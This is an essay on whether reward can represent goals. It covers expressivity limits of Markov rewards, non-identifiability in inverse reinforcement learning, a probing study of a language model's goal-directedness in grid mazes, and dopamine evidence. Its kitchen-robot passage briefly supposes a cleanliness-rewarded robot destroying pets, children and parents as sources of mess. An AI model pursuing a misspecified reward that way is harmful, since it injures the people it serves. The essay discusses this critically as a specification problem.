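Many people would take $900,000 for certain over an even chance of $2 million. Economists usually model this caution with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the money increases, and a person with this utility obeys the first four axioms. Skalse and Abate proved that Markov rewards can't reproduce such a utility. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns differ only in scale and by a constant, so one return can't be a curved function of the other. Intuitively, whether a gamble is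 worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already won, and a Markov reward doesn't depend on past winnings.

Memory solves this problem too. If the state includes a running total, the designer can set each step's reward to the change in utility. This helps to settle a disagreement with *Reward is enough* (2021), in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton defended scalar reward (reward that is a single number). *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes their claim that such a signal can represent "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". The claim is true if the state can include the running total, but generally false otherwise.

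Some other kinds of caution can't be expressed by any reward. Suppose an investor scores a prospect by its average minus three times its variance. A sure total of 1 scores 1, and a fair coin toss between 1 and 2 scores 0.75, so the investor prefers the sure total. Now suppose a second fair coin decides whether the investor gets the chosen prospect or a total of 10. Choosing the sure total now scores −55.25 and choosing the coin toss scores −48.81, so the preference reverses, which violates Independence. Even a reward that depends on the whole history can't express this ranking, because its expected value always obeys Independence.

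Some goals with several parts can also be expressed as a reward, and others can't. Bowling and colleagues mention a driverless taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Leaving out energy use, suppose three driving styles score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on safety and punctuality. An owner who judges each trip by the worse of its two scores will choose the third style. No weighted sum of the scores ranks that style first, because with positive weights that add up to 1, it always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5. Skalse and Abate proved that if a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several expected returns, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards can too, so most such rankings can't be expressed as a Markov reward.

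A critic can still satisfy this owner if it records both scores and gives the lower one as the reward at the end of the trip. But suppose the owner instead judges the taxi by the lower of its two long-run average scores. The first and second styles each score 0, while a taxi that tosses a coin between them before every trip averages 5 on both, so the owner prefers the coin toss. Under Independence, someone indifferent between two options must also be indifferent to a coin toss between them, so no reward can express what this owner wants.

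Vamplew and colleagues add goals with strict priorities, such as one where any gain in safety outweighs any gain in punctuality. Such goals break Continuity, because no chance of better punctuality, however large, makes up for even the smallest chance of reduced safety.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, think that living things have goals of this kind. They concede that a single reward can represent many drives, because a fixed formula can combine the drives and the state can record which one is urgent. But they argue that hunger, temperature and similar variables have lethal limits, so an animal needs to keep them within bounds rather than maximise anything. Their example is gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. Say that foraging brings 10 units of food and a 2% chance of death, staying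 put brings neither, and the budget is 1%. The best plan is to forage half the time. The animal therefore prefers staying to foraging, but prefers an even chance of foraging or staying to staying for certain, which again violates Independence. If a single reward makes foraging better than staying, the best plan is always to forage, and if it makes foraging worse, the best plan is never to forage. If it makes them equal, never foraging is as good as foraging half the time, so no reward singles out the best plan.

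The logic is sound, but it's less clear that animals set limits on probabilities. An animal that simply treats death as very bad, and weighs it against food, can be described quite well by a single reward.

Hamidi and Deacon's other objection is to Completeness. They argue that evolution doesn't rank grass against grasshoppers, because each is viable in its own niche and survival only requires passing a threshold, not optimising a quantity. This objection seems weaker, because Completeness is about one agent's preferences and doesn't require a ranking of species. A bare threshold also satisfies Completeness, since an agent can prefer any outcome above it to any outcome below it and be indifferent between outcomes on the same side. A reward of 1 for staying alive would express those preferences.

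A better case against Completeness comes from ethics. In their 2024 paper, Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that one thing can only be greater than another in some respect, such as length or mass. If there is no common respect in which to compare justice with happiness, a person may have no preference between more of one and more of the other. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would accept a small bribe to switch, while someone who can't compare the two might refuse a bribe to switch either way. A reward function can't represent this inability to compare, because it has to give both options a number.

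Skalse and Abate describe another kind of goal, such as "always be able to return to the start", which concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the others, but no single reward function expresses this goal in every environment. This seriously limits reinforcement learning, where the designer often doesn't know the environment in advance. Abel and colleagues found a similar limit for tasks defined as sets of acceptable policies. Such a task may have a reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them.

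Bowling and colleagues, who defend scalar reward, answer the evidence of human irrationality by separating goals from behaviour, since a person may pursue a consistent goal badly. Of goals with constraints on averages, they say only that these don't always fit their notion of goals and purposes. There is an argument for excluding such goals, so this reply doesn't win merely by definition. Suppose the foraging animal's coin comes up "forage". The animal now faces a 2% risk, which is above its limit, so its goal requires it to stay after all. An agent whose goal obeys Independence never has to abandon its plan in this way.

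The argument is strong for a single agent facing a single gamble, but less convincing for a regulator who wants to cap the average accident rate of ten thousand taxis, a goal most people would call sensible. The regulator can count the whole fleet's accidents, though, so a reward that depends on the fleet's record could come close to expressing the cap.

Silver and colleagues also argued that a method for the general problem, maximising one cumulative reward, will solve the special cases too. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is itself a special case, a list of rewards with one entry. They are right that a list can express more goals. But an agent may still be able to learn a goal that no reward function expresses. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints and some kinds of risk, and they sketch others.

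### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, is best known for proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This is a different and stronger claim than the reward hypothesis. The reward hypothesis is about which goals people can express as rewards, so one could accept it and still doubt that pursuing a reward would produce language or social skill.

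Their example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things belong, and persuade young children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, answers that the robot might instead destroy every source of mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. People would have to rule this out beforehand, using knowledge that the reward doesn't provide. This is a good reason to worry about the robot, but it doesn't refute the claim, because destroying every source of mess would also take plenty of perception and planning.

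Glukhov's argument about entrepreneurs is more relevant. The typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, so money doesn't explain why people innovate. Someone who thinks every goal can be expressed as a reward can add "calling" or "personal fulfilment" to the reward, but Glukhov objects that nobody can then say what entrepreneurs maximise, or how they know they are maximising it.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could give rise to knowledge, learning and imitation, but doubt that it is enough for adapting to new goals. If the taxi's owner decides that safety now matters twice as much, an agent that has learned about safety and punctuality separately can recalculate at once, while one that has only received their sum can't separate the two. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further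 and proposes eliminating the reward function altogether. It argues that maximising reward makes it hard to build solutions out of reusable and interpretable parts. Both objections are about how well an agent can learn from a reward, so they would stand even if every goal could be expressed as one.

The same is true of the most radical recent proposal, which Precup, a co-author of *Reward is enough*, helped to write. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that real agents rarely observe a complete state and have to construct one. People tidy a desk before working, keep notes, and rotate Tetris pieces on the screen instead of in their heads. Such actions may well lead to more reward eventually, but an agent that learned only from reward would struggle to discover them, because the reward comes much later and standard algorithms treat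 the missing information as noise. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that agents in such environments need a second principle, coherence, meaning a good fit between the agent and its surroundings.

They express this mathematically by replacing the ordinary numbers in a value estimate with complex numbers, which have an angle as well as a size. In their scheme, features represent how the environment appears to the agent, and weights represent what the agent values. If a feature and its weight both have size 1 and their angles match, their product is 1. If the angles are 60 degrees apart, the real part falls to 0.5, and an imaginary part of about 0.87 reflects the mismatch. An agent could therefore increase the real part of its value estimate by reducing the mismatch, without receiving more reward.

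Harutyunyan and colleagues offer no algorithm or experiment, and they acknowledge that the technical work is still to come. Their best evidence is that many working systems already train on additional objectives that help the agent represent its surroundings. This shows that learning from reward alone is often inefficient. To show that reward alone is insufficient, they would need a task that agents with the additional principle can learn but agents trained only on reward can't, however much experience they get.

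## Can an agent's reward be worked out from its behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) suggested using it to copy skilled behaviour and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. If reward were an ordinary empirical quantity, observing enough behaviour should reveal it.

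Ng and Russell found that an agent's behaviour often doesn't determine its reward. Even if an observer knows the agent's whole policy and knows that it is optimal, many reward functions still fit. One is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Multiplying any reward function that fits by a positive number gives another that fits. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, but this rule provides no evidence that the agent has that reward.

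### Two rewards for one corridor

Other candidates differ in ways that look more important. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with three positions, A, B and G. At A and B it can step forward or wait, and the run ends at G. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Under a "prize" reward, the robot gets 10 for moving from B to G and 0 for every other action. Under a "split" reward, it gets 4.5 for moving from A to B, 5 for moving from B to G, 0 for waiting at A and −0.5 for waiting at B.

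| Choice | Value with the prize reward | Value with the split reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step forward at A | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
| Wait once at A, then go | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Step forward at B | 10 | 5 |
| Wait once at B, then go | 9 | 4 |

Stepping forward is always best in both columns, and waiting one step lowers the return by 0.9 at A and 1 at B. Even an imperfect robot that waits more often when waiting lowers the return less would behave the same way under either reward.

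The split reward comes from the prize reward by potential-based shaping, a general recipe for bonuses that cancel out, like the marathon runner's:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the robot leaves, s′ is the state it enters, and Φ, the potential, is any number the designer chooses for each state. With Φ(B) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the first move earns a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the second earns 10 + 0 − 5 = 5. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel, except for the potential of the starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, it is the only change guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment.

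Watching the robot learn may not help either. Suppose one Q-learning robot receives the split reward and starts with all its estimates at 0, while another receives the prize reward and starts with its estimates at B set to 5. On the first move from A, the first robot receives 4.5 and adds an estimated future reward of 0. The second receives nothing and adds 0.9 × 5, which is also 4.5, so both make the same update. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that two such learners make the same updates throughout learning, and that for a broad class of policies nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour. Under those policies, an observer couldn't tell whether a robot was rewarded for reaching B or started with higher estimates there.

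The two rewards rank every plan in the same order, so in Abel and Ho's terms they mean the same thing. If "reward" refers only to that ordering, an observer who can't choose between them has missed no fact about the agent's reward.

### When the ambiguity does harm

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, count ambiguity as harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result for the intended use. For example, an engineer who wants another robot to walk the same corridor can use either reward, or even a reward of 1 for stepping forward and 0 for waiting.

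The choice of reward can matter when the environment changes. Suppose the engineer has attached the split rewards to actions, so that "step forward at A" earns 4.5 whatever happens next, and the door between A and B then jams. Pushing at the door earns nothing under the prize reward, but under the split reward it earns 4.5 at every step, a discounted total of 45, so the robot will push forever. The original recipe avoids this because it rewards the robot for arriving at B, not for trying to. But many methods infer rewards for actions, averaged over the old environment's probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that such rewards can fit the observed behaviour equally well and still predict different behaviour once those probabilities change.

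Random outcomes make the reward even harder to work out. Suppose a lever opens a red room half the time and a blue room otherwise, and each visit ends there. Behaviour can reveal only the average reward for pulling the lever. If that average is 10, each room might be worth 10, or the red one might be worth 1,000 and the blue one −980. An engineer who then builds a lever that always opens the blue room can't tell from the earlier behaviour what pulling it is worth. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment changes the probabilities of outcomes. The result assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, as they do in most real tasks.

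### Does the agent want this, or is it bad at wanting something else?

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that inferring a reward from a policy requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual assumption is that the agent is optimal or nearly optimal, but people are neither, and they make systematic errors.

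Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore treat an agent as a reward function paired with a "planner" that turns any reward function into a policy. They show that every policy fits very different pairs. The corridor robot might be a rational agent that maximises the prize reward R, an anti-rational agent that minimises its reward −R, or an agent with no reward that follows the fixed rule "step forward". Observing the robot in more environments won't distinguish the rational agent from the anti-rational one, because minimising −R is always the same as maximising R.

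Most scientists would answer that we should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, which is the most general formal version of Occam's razor they know of. On this measure, the anti-rational pair adds only two minus signs. The fixed rule, "follow this policy, with a reward of zero", does even better. It is barely longer than the shortest program for the policy itself, and no pair can be much shorter than that program, because any planner and reward that fit the policy can be used to compute the policy.

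A realistic description of a person will probably be longer, because it has to include where the person goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people's preferences would need a figure for each such bias, and no one can tell from their choices alone which part of a price is preference and which part is error. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that the realistic description is longer as a conjecture, backed by qualitative arguments. They also concede that someone could design a programming language in which the right description is short.

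The fixed-rule description is less of a problem than it seems. In a large maze, the shortest program for a competent robot's policy may well be one that searches for the exit. The rule would then effectively contain the goal, even though the reward is described as zero. The anti-rational description is harder to dismiss once somebody acts on it. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that if two theories make exactly the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people use to predict. But a helper that believes a person wants −R, and competently pursues it for them, will do them as much harm as it can. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the planner, any policy the helper follows could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

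Yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what counts as a sensible desire or a mistake. They call these assumptions normative and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".

### What narrows the set

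An observer who knows the planner can infer much more about the reward, especially if the robot makes mistakes. A perfectly rational robot's choices reveal only which action it ranks first. In a common model of noisy choice, the robot instead chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the action's value. If stepping forward is worth 1 more than the alternative at B and 0.9 more at A, the robot steps forward 73% of the time at B and 71% of the time at A. An observer can count these choices and calculate the differences in value from them.

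The gaps still don't separate present reward from future reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain this by counting. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *n* × *k* unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state. For a closely related model of noisy choice, they proved that an observer can assign any value to each state and find exactly one reward function that fits both those values and the behaviour.

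An observer can tell the two rewards apart by watching a second agent. Suppose another noisy robot has the same reward as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. If the reward is the prize, stepping forward at A is worth 5 and waiting once is worth 2.5, so the robot steps forward 92% of the time. If the reward is split, the figures are 7 and 3.5, and the robot steps forward 97% of the time. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour under the same reward with two known discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant.

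The environments must be sufficiently different for the agents' behaviour to reveal their reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when two environments aren't enough, which happens if a potential for one and another potential for the other turn the true reward into the same false one. The agents must also share a reward, which is easier to arrange for two copies of a robot than for two people.

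Economists have long faced the same problem when they infer people's preferences from sequences of choices. One solution is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. For example, if the robot could leave the corridor at B for a payment, it would refuse anything below 10 with the prize reward and accept anything above 5 with the split reward. These choices can distinguish the two rewards only if the economist already knows what the payment is worth to the robot. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a model that assumes the wrong reward for that action can fit all the behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions.

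They also describe two explanations of noisy choices that no choice data could distinguish. In the economists' models, people always choose what is best for them, but the observer can't see all their reasons. In much of machine learning, the agent itself randomises, as if it valued variety. Under standard assumptions, both explanations give the same formula for the probability of each choice.

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and how much this ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and that its route recommendations improved by 16–24%. Recommending routes on existing roads doesn't require choosing between rewards that favour the same routes. Predicting how Danes would respond to a large cut in the tax on new cars is harder, because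 Denmark has always had high car taxes and past behaviour offers little guidance. The economists who made this prediction had to rely on their model's assumptions about preferences.

Asking people to compare behaviours can reveal more about reward than watching them act. According to Skalse and colleagues, people's comparisons of short clips, including single steps, determine the reward of every possible step if their errors follow the noisy-choice model exactly. Errorless answers would reveal less, because someone who always prefers the better clip never shows how much better it is. The result depends heavily on the form of the errors, though, and Skalse and colleagues accept that real people rarely match such models.

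### Recovering a language model's reward

Language models seem like good subjects because an observer can sample their answers as often as needed. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to models trained to be less toxic. The best recovered reward predicted human preferences with over 80% accuracy, but they also found that different rewards could fit the same model.

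For example, we can treat a language model's prompt as a state and its whole answer as a single action. If the model gives answer X to a prompt four times as often as answer Y, then under the noisy-choice model X's reward exceeds Y's by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, multiplied by an unknown noise level. An observer can't use the answers to compare rewards between prompts.

The calculation would also work for a model that had only ever learned to imitate text. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always set the reward of an action equal to the logarithm of its probability, and this reward will fit the behaviour perfectly. So a good fit can't show that a language model has a reward, or that anyone trained it with one. To show either, the recovered reward would have to predict something it wasn't fitted to, such as the model's choices in a new kind of task.

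### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers measure how well an agent's behaviour fits some goal, which is easier than identifying its reward. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), MacDermott and colleagues (2024) score an agent by how well a supposed utility function predicts what it does. For example, "It wants to reach G" predicts every move of a robot that always steps forward, but does little to predict the moves of one that wanders. Such a score can show that a goal is a useful description, but it can't single one out, because the prize and split rewards predict behaviour equally well.

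An agent's ability complicates these measures, because the agent may fail at a goal it is pursuing. Arghal and colleagues credit a 2025 study led by Tom Everitt with a measure that accounts for the agent's relevant abilities and, in language models, differs measurably from plain performance. An agent may also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings, which is the possibility Arghal and colleagues tested.

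Researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The map showed the whole grid, so the researchers could calculate the best moves exactly. On the smallest grids 97% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. All of its moves were optimal on open floors, but only 67% were in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

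Keys affected the model's behaviour even when it didn't need them. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In another layout with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs there, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer inferring the model's reward from these runs might reasonably include a small bonus for keys, although the task had no such bonus. The runs don't show whether the model valued keys or was merely distracted by them.

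In the second half of the study, Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to guess the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe was right about 70% of the time. It placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but was poor at identifying walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the maps reconstructed from these guesses. On average, 58% of the model's mistakes on the real grid were optimal moves on the reconstructed one.

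This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But some of the overlap must be chance, because on an open floor two of the four moves often bring the model closer to the goal. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the reconstructed maps.

Other probes predicted the model's first move correctly 42% of the time from its activity just before its written reasoning and 66% of the time from its activity just after, against 25% for guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, the activity before the reasoning gave better predictions, although the probes got all five moves right only 7% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore seems to have at least a rough plan.

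The researchers had written the goal into the prompt, so the study shows how one might check whether a model is pursuing a known goal, which is very different from discovering an unknown one.

An agent's beliefs and goals are generally hard to separate when the observer knows neither, because different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. Planning works out a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from the policy and the world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to work out the world model from the policy and the goals. The method gives an agent either-or goals and infers from its choices which option it treats as more likely to succeed. If the agent does as well as possible on goals with up to 51 steps, the method estimates the probability of a fifty-fifty event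 to within 0.1. The agent only has to be competent, but the observer has to know its goals.

### A summary of choices or a state inside the agent?

Suppose an observer does everything right and recovers a single reward function. People still disagree about what they would then have found.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. This works well for chess programs, whose opponents do better to think about the program's goals than its circuits. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way really does have beliefs and desires, even if it has no separate internal part for each one. MacDermott and colleagues built their measure on this idea.

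Revealed preference theory, which goes back to Paul Samuelson, is a similar tradition in economics. On this view, the utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms guarantee only summarises a person's choices, so it is an intervening variable in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense. Armstrong and Mindermann accept revealed preference as an approximation but warn against taking it too far, because failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail.

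Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), take the opposite view, that preferences are real mental states, on a par with electrons, which would make them hypothetical constructs. They argue that economists' theories can be about more than choices even though their evidence consists of choices. Samir Okasha, in *On the interpretation of decision theory* (2016), thinks the right reading depends on the purpose. Okasha prefers the mental reading for describing how agents behave, but thinks the behavioural one is indispensable for saying how they ought to choose.

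The corridor robots example supports Dietrich and List on one point, because here the reward signal is a fact that behaviour can't reveal. One robot receives a reward of 4.5 for reaching B, while the other starts out optimistic about B. An engineer can open both machines and find the 4.5 in the first robot's reward record and the 5 in the second's starting estimates, but a strict behaviourist would have to say there is no real difference in reward between them.

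This doesn't help much with a trained language model that no longer receives any reward, because nothing inside it is labelled "reward" or "goal". Its developers may still have the reward function they trained it with, but that isn't necessarily what the model pursues. The 2019 essay *Utility ≠ Reward* contrasts a behavioural approach to finding a system's objective, such as inverse reinforcement learning, with an internal approach, which tries to understand the algorithm the system runs. The essay argues for the internal approach as more explanatory, but says that nobody has yet defined an internal goal precisely.

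The behavioural reading also requires knowing what the agent believes. Someone who takes the left path because they believe it leads to a lake doesn't reveal a preference for the swamp that is really there. Johanna Thoma, in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2021), accepts that the theory has to consider how agents see their options, but argues that preference itself can still be a matter of behaviour. The grid study fits this compromise quite well, since the researchers get the model's apparent beliefs from the reconstructed maps but still judge its goal by its moves.

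The claim that a model has an internal goal requires stronger evidence. Altering the supposed internal state should change the behaviour in the way we would expect from the goal. Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to test this by replacing parts of the model's internal activity with activity from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the points where their probes had decoded the map had no effect. A probe can therefore find information about the goal in places where altering that information doesn't change what the model does.

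## Is there a measurable reward in animals and people?

Psychologists can't look up a rat's reward function, so they first identified reward by its effect on behaviour. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, from the early twentieth century, holds that animals come to repeat actions that lead to a satisfying state of affairs. Thorndike also defined such a state by behaviour: the animal does nothing to avoid it and often works to reach or keep it. B. F. Skinner later defined a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens the behaviour it follows.

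Defining a reinforcer as whatever strengthens behaviour looks circular, because "reinforcers strengthen behaviour" then seems true by definition and explains nothing. The psychologist Leo Postman wrote that a critic could easily reword Thorndike's definition as "the animal does what it does because it does it".

### Sunflower seeds in a maze

Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, answered with a thought experiment. A Martian who has never felt hunger or pleasure watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left about as often as right, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. Turning right brings the rat closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also twists the rat's body to the right and leads to a knotty wooden box with a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds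 make a difference, and only when the rat hasn't eaten for a while.

"Seeds strengthen right turns in hungry rats" is a factual claim that the experiment could have refuted. The Martian then makes the seeds depend on other actions, such as pulling a chain or rolling a marble, and finds that they strengthen those too. Meehl called the general finding the Weak Law of Effect: a stimulus that strengthens one action an animal can learn will strengthen any other. An experimenter who has tested seeds in the maze can therefore predict that they will also strengthen lever pressing. Meehl compared this to saying that a door keeps closing because it has a spring. People learn by experiment what springs do, and can then use that knowledge to explain a particular door.

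So the law has content, but it could still be false. Meehl left this open and mentioned one kind of exception. A very hungry cat would probably never learn to carry fresh liver across a room, put it in a box and come back for food, because it would eat the liver.

### Running for food and eating for exercise

Premack (1959), in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, based an account of reinforcement on "measurable properties of behavior". In this account, the opportunity to do one activity reinforces any other activity that the animal is less likely to do. An experimenter can find out which of two activities is more likely by letting the animal do both freely and recording how long it spends on each.

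In *Rate Differential Reinforcement in Monkey Manipulation*, Premack gave four Cebus monkeys four objects to operate, first one at a time and then in pairs, and measured how likely each monkey was to use each object. He then locked one object of a pair and unlocked it only when the monkey operated the other. *Reinforcement in Applied Settings* (Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan, 1991) reports that access to the same object reinforced some actions but not others, which contradicts the Weak Law.

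The same two activities can also swap roles. Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner (1967) describe how Premack made rats more likely to run than drink at one time, and more likely to drink than run at another. Each time, the chance to do the more likely activity reinforced the other one. Meehl's seeds are a special case of this rule. If a hungry rat is more likely to eat than to do anything else, food will reinforce everything else it can do.

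Premack's rule was still too narrow. William Timberlake and James Allison argued in 1974 that an activity can reinforce a more likely one, provided that the schedule would otherwise leave the animal with less of it than usual. Suppose a rat with free access to a wheel and food runs 300 turns and eats 60 pellets in a session. If it now has to run 15 turns for each pellet, its usual 300 turns will earn only 20 pellets, so it should run more. If it instead has to eat three pellets for every five turns of the wheel, its usual 60 pellets will earn only 100 turns, so it should eat more. In general, the schedule reinforces the first activity if

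amount required ÷ access earned > usual amount of the first activity ÷ usual amount of the second

The inequality is 15 ÷ 1 > 300 ÷ 60 for running to eat, and 3 ÷ 5 > 60 ÷ 300 for eating to run.

*Reversibility of reinforcement between eating and running by schedule changes* (Timberlake and Wozny, 1979) tested the idea on nine rats, six of which completed both schedules. As in the example, a rat that kept to its usual amount of one activity would earn a third of its usual amount of the other. The rats ran more when running earned food and ate more when eating earned running. The researchers kept them at 90% of their normal weight throughout, so a change in hunger can't explain the reversal.

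A rat that can't use the wheel has more time to eat, and this alone might have increased its eating. To check this, the researchers gave the rats the same reduced access without requiring them to earn it. The rats did less of the other activity than when they had to earn access, so the requirement itself had an effect.

A reward that comes right after a behavior doesn't always reinforce it. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan report that thirsty rats didn't run more when they happened to drink just after running, with no schedule linking the two. A schedule that let the rats run and drink in their usual proportions had no effect either.

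On this evidence, a pellet has no fixed reward value. What reinforces a rat's behaviour depends on how a schedule compares with what the rat would do if left alone. An experimenter can measure both before any learning happens, which answers the charge of circularity more fully than Meehl did. But the experimenter is measuring how much the rat runs and eats, not a number that it receives. A modeller could reproduce the results with a reward function in which pellets are worth less the more the rat has eaten, but would have to infer that function from behaviour.

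### Dopamine and prediction errors

Brain recordings seemed to offer something closer to a log. The relevant quantity is the temporal-difference error, which compares what a learner gets with what it expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the estimated value of the previous state, and V(s′) is that of the new one. The learner adds a fraction of δ to V(s). Suppose that a tone comes before a drop of juice with a reward of 1, and that γ is 1 because the delay is short. With a fraction of 0.1, the first pairing produces an error of 1 and raises the tone's value to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9 and raises the value to 0.19. After many pairings the value is close to 1, and the errors look like this:

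| Event | r | V(s′) | V(s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice comes without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The tone sounds unexpectedly | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Juice follows the tone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No juice follows the tone | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. The neurons fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted juice, the neurons fired the burst at the signal, and their firing changed little when the juice arrived. If the juice failed to arrive, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment it was due.

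This is impressive evidence for the theory, but it concerns the error δ rather than the reward r. When the monkey gets the juice it expects, the error is zero even though the reward is 1. To work out r from δ, a researcher would also need to know the monkey's value estimates. Even a perfect recording of δ would be the same for the two corridor robots that learned identically, although only one received a reward for its first move.

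Other experiments compare dopamine with economic utility. In 2014, William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Schultz offered two monkeys choices involving risky amounts of juice and inferred each monkey's utility function from what it chose. The monkeys sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were large. Their dopamine responses to juice reflected the same utility function, growing with the utility that extra juice added rather than simply with its volume. The responses might not have matched the choices, so the match is some of the best evidence that reward is more than a modeller's summary, although it comes from two monkeys and one kind of reward.

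It is less clear that the brain uses a single number. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how large a reward must be to make them fire more than usual rather than less. Hamidi and Deacon cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which individual dopamine neurons encoded errors about different features of a situation. They also cite a 2025 study by Weber and colleagues, which found that reward signals from the body travel along several independent pathways before reaching dopamine neurons.

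The first two findings are stronger evidence against a single error signal than against a single reward, because a brain could compute many errors from one reward. The separate pathways are more direct evidence against a single reward, though the brain might still combine their signals later.

Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021), in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*, describe experiments that raise a more basic doubt. Researchers caused learning by artificially activating dopamine neurons, but it didn't work by changing values as the theory predicts. Other causal experiments support the theory. Eckstein and colleagues also note that the link between dopamine and prediction errors varies considerably with the details of an experiment, and that dopamine has roles in movement and mental effort.

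### What a fitted model measures

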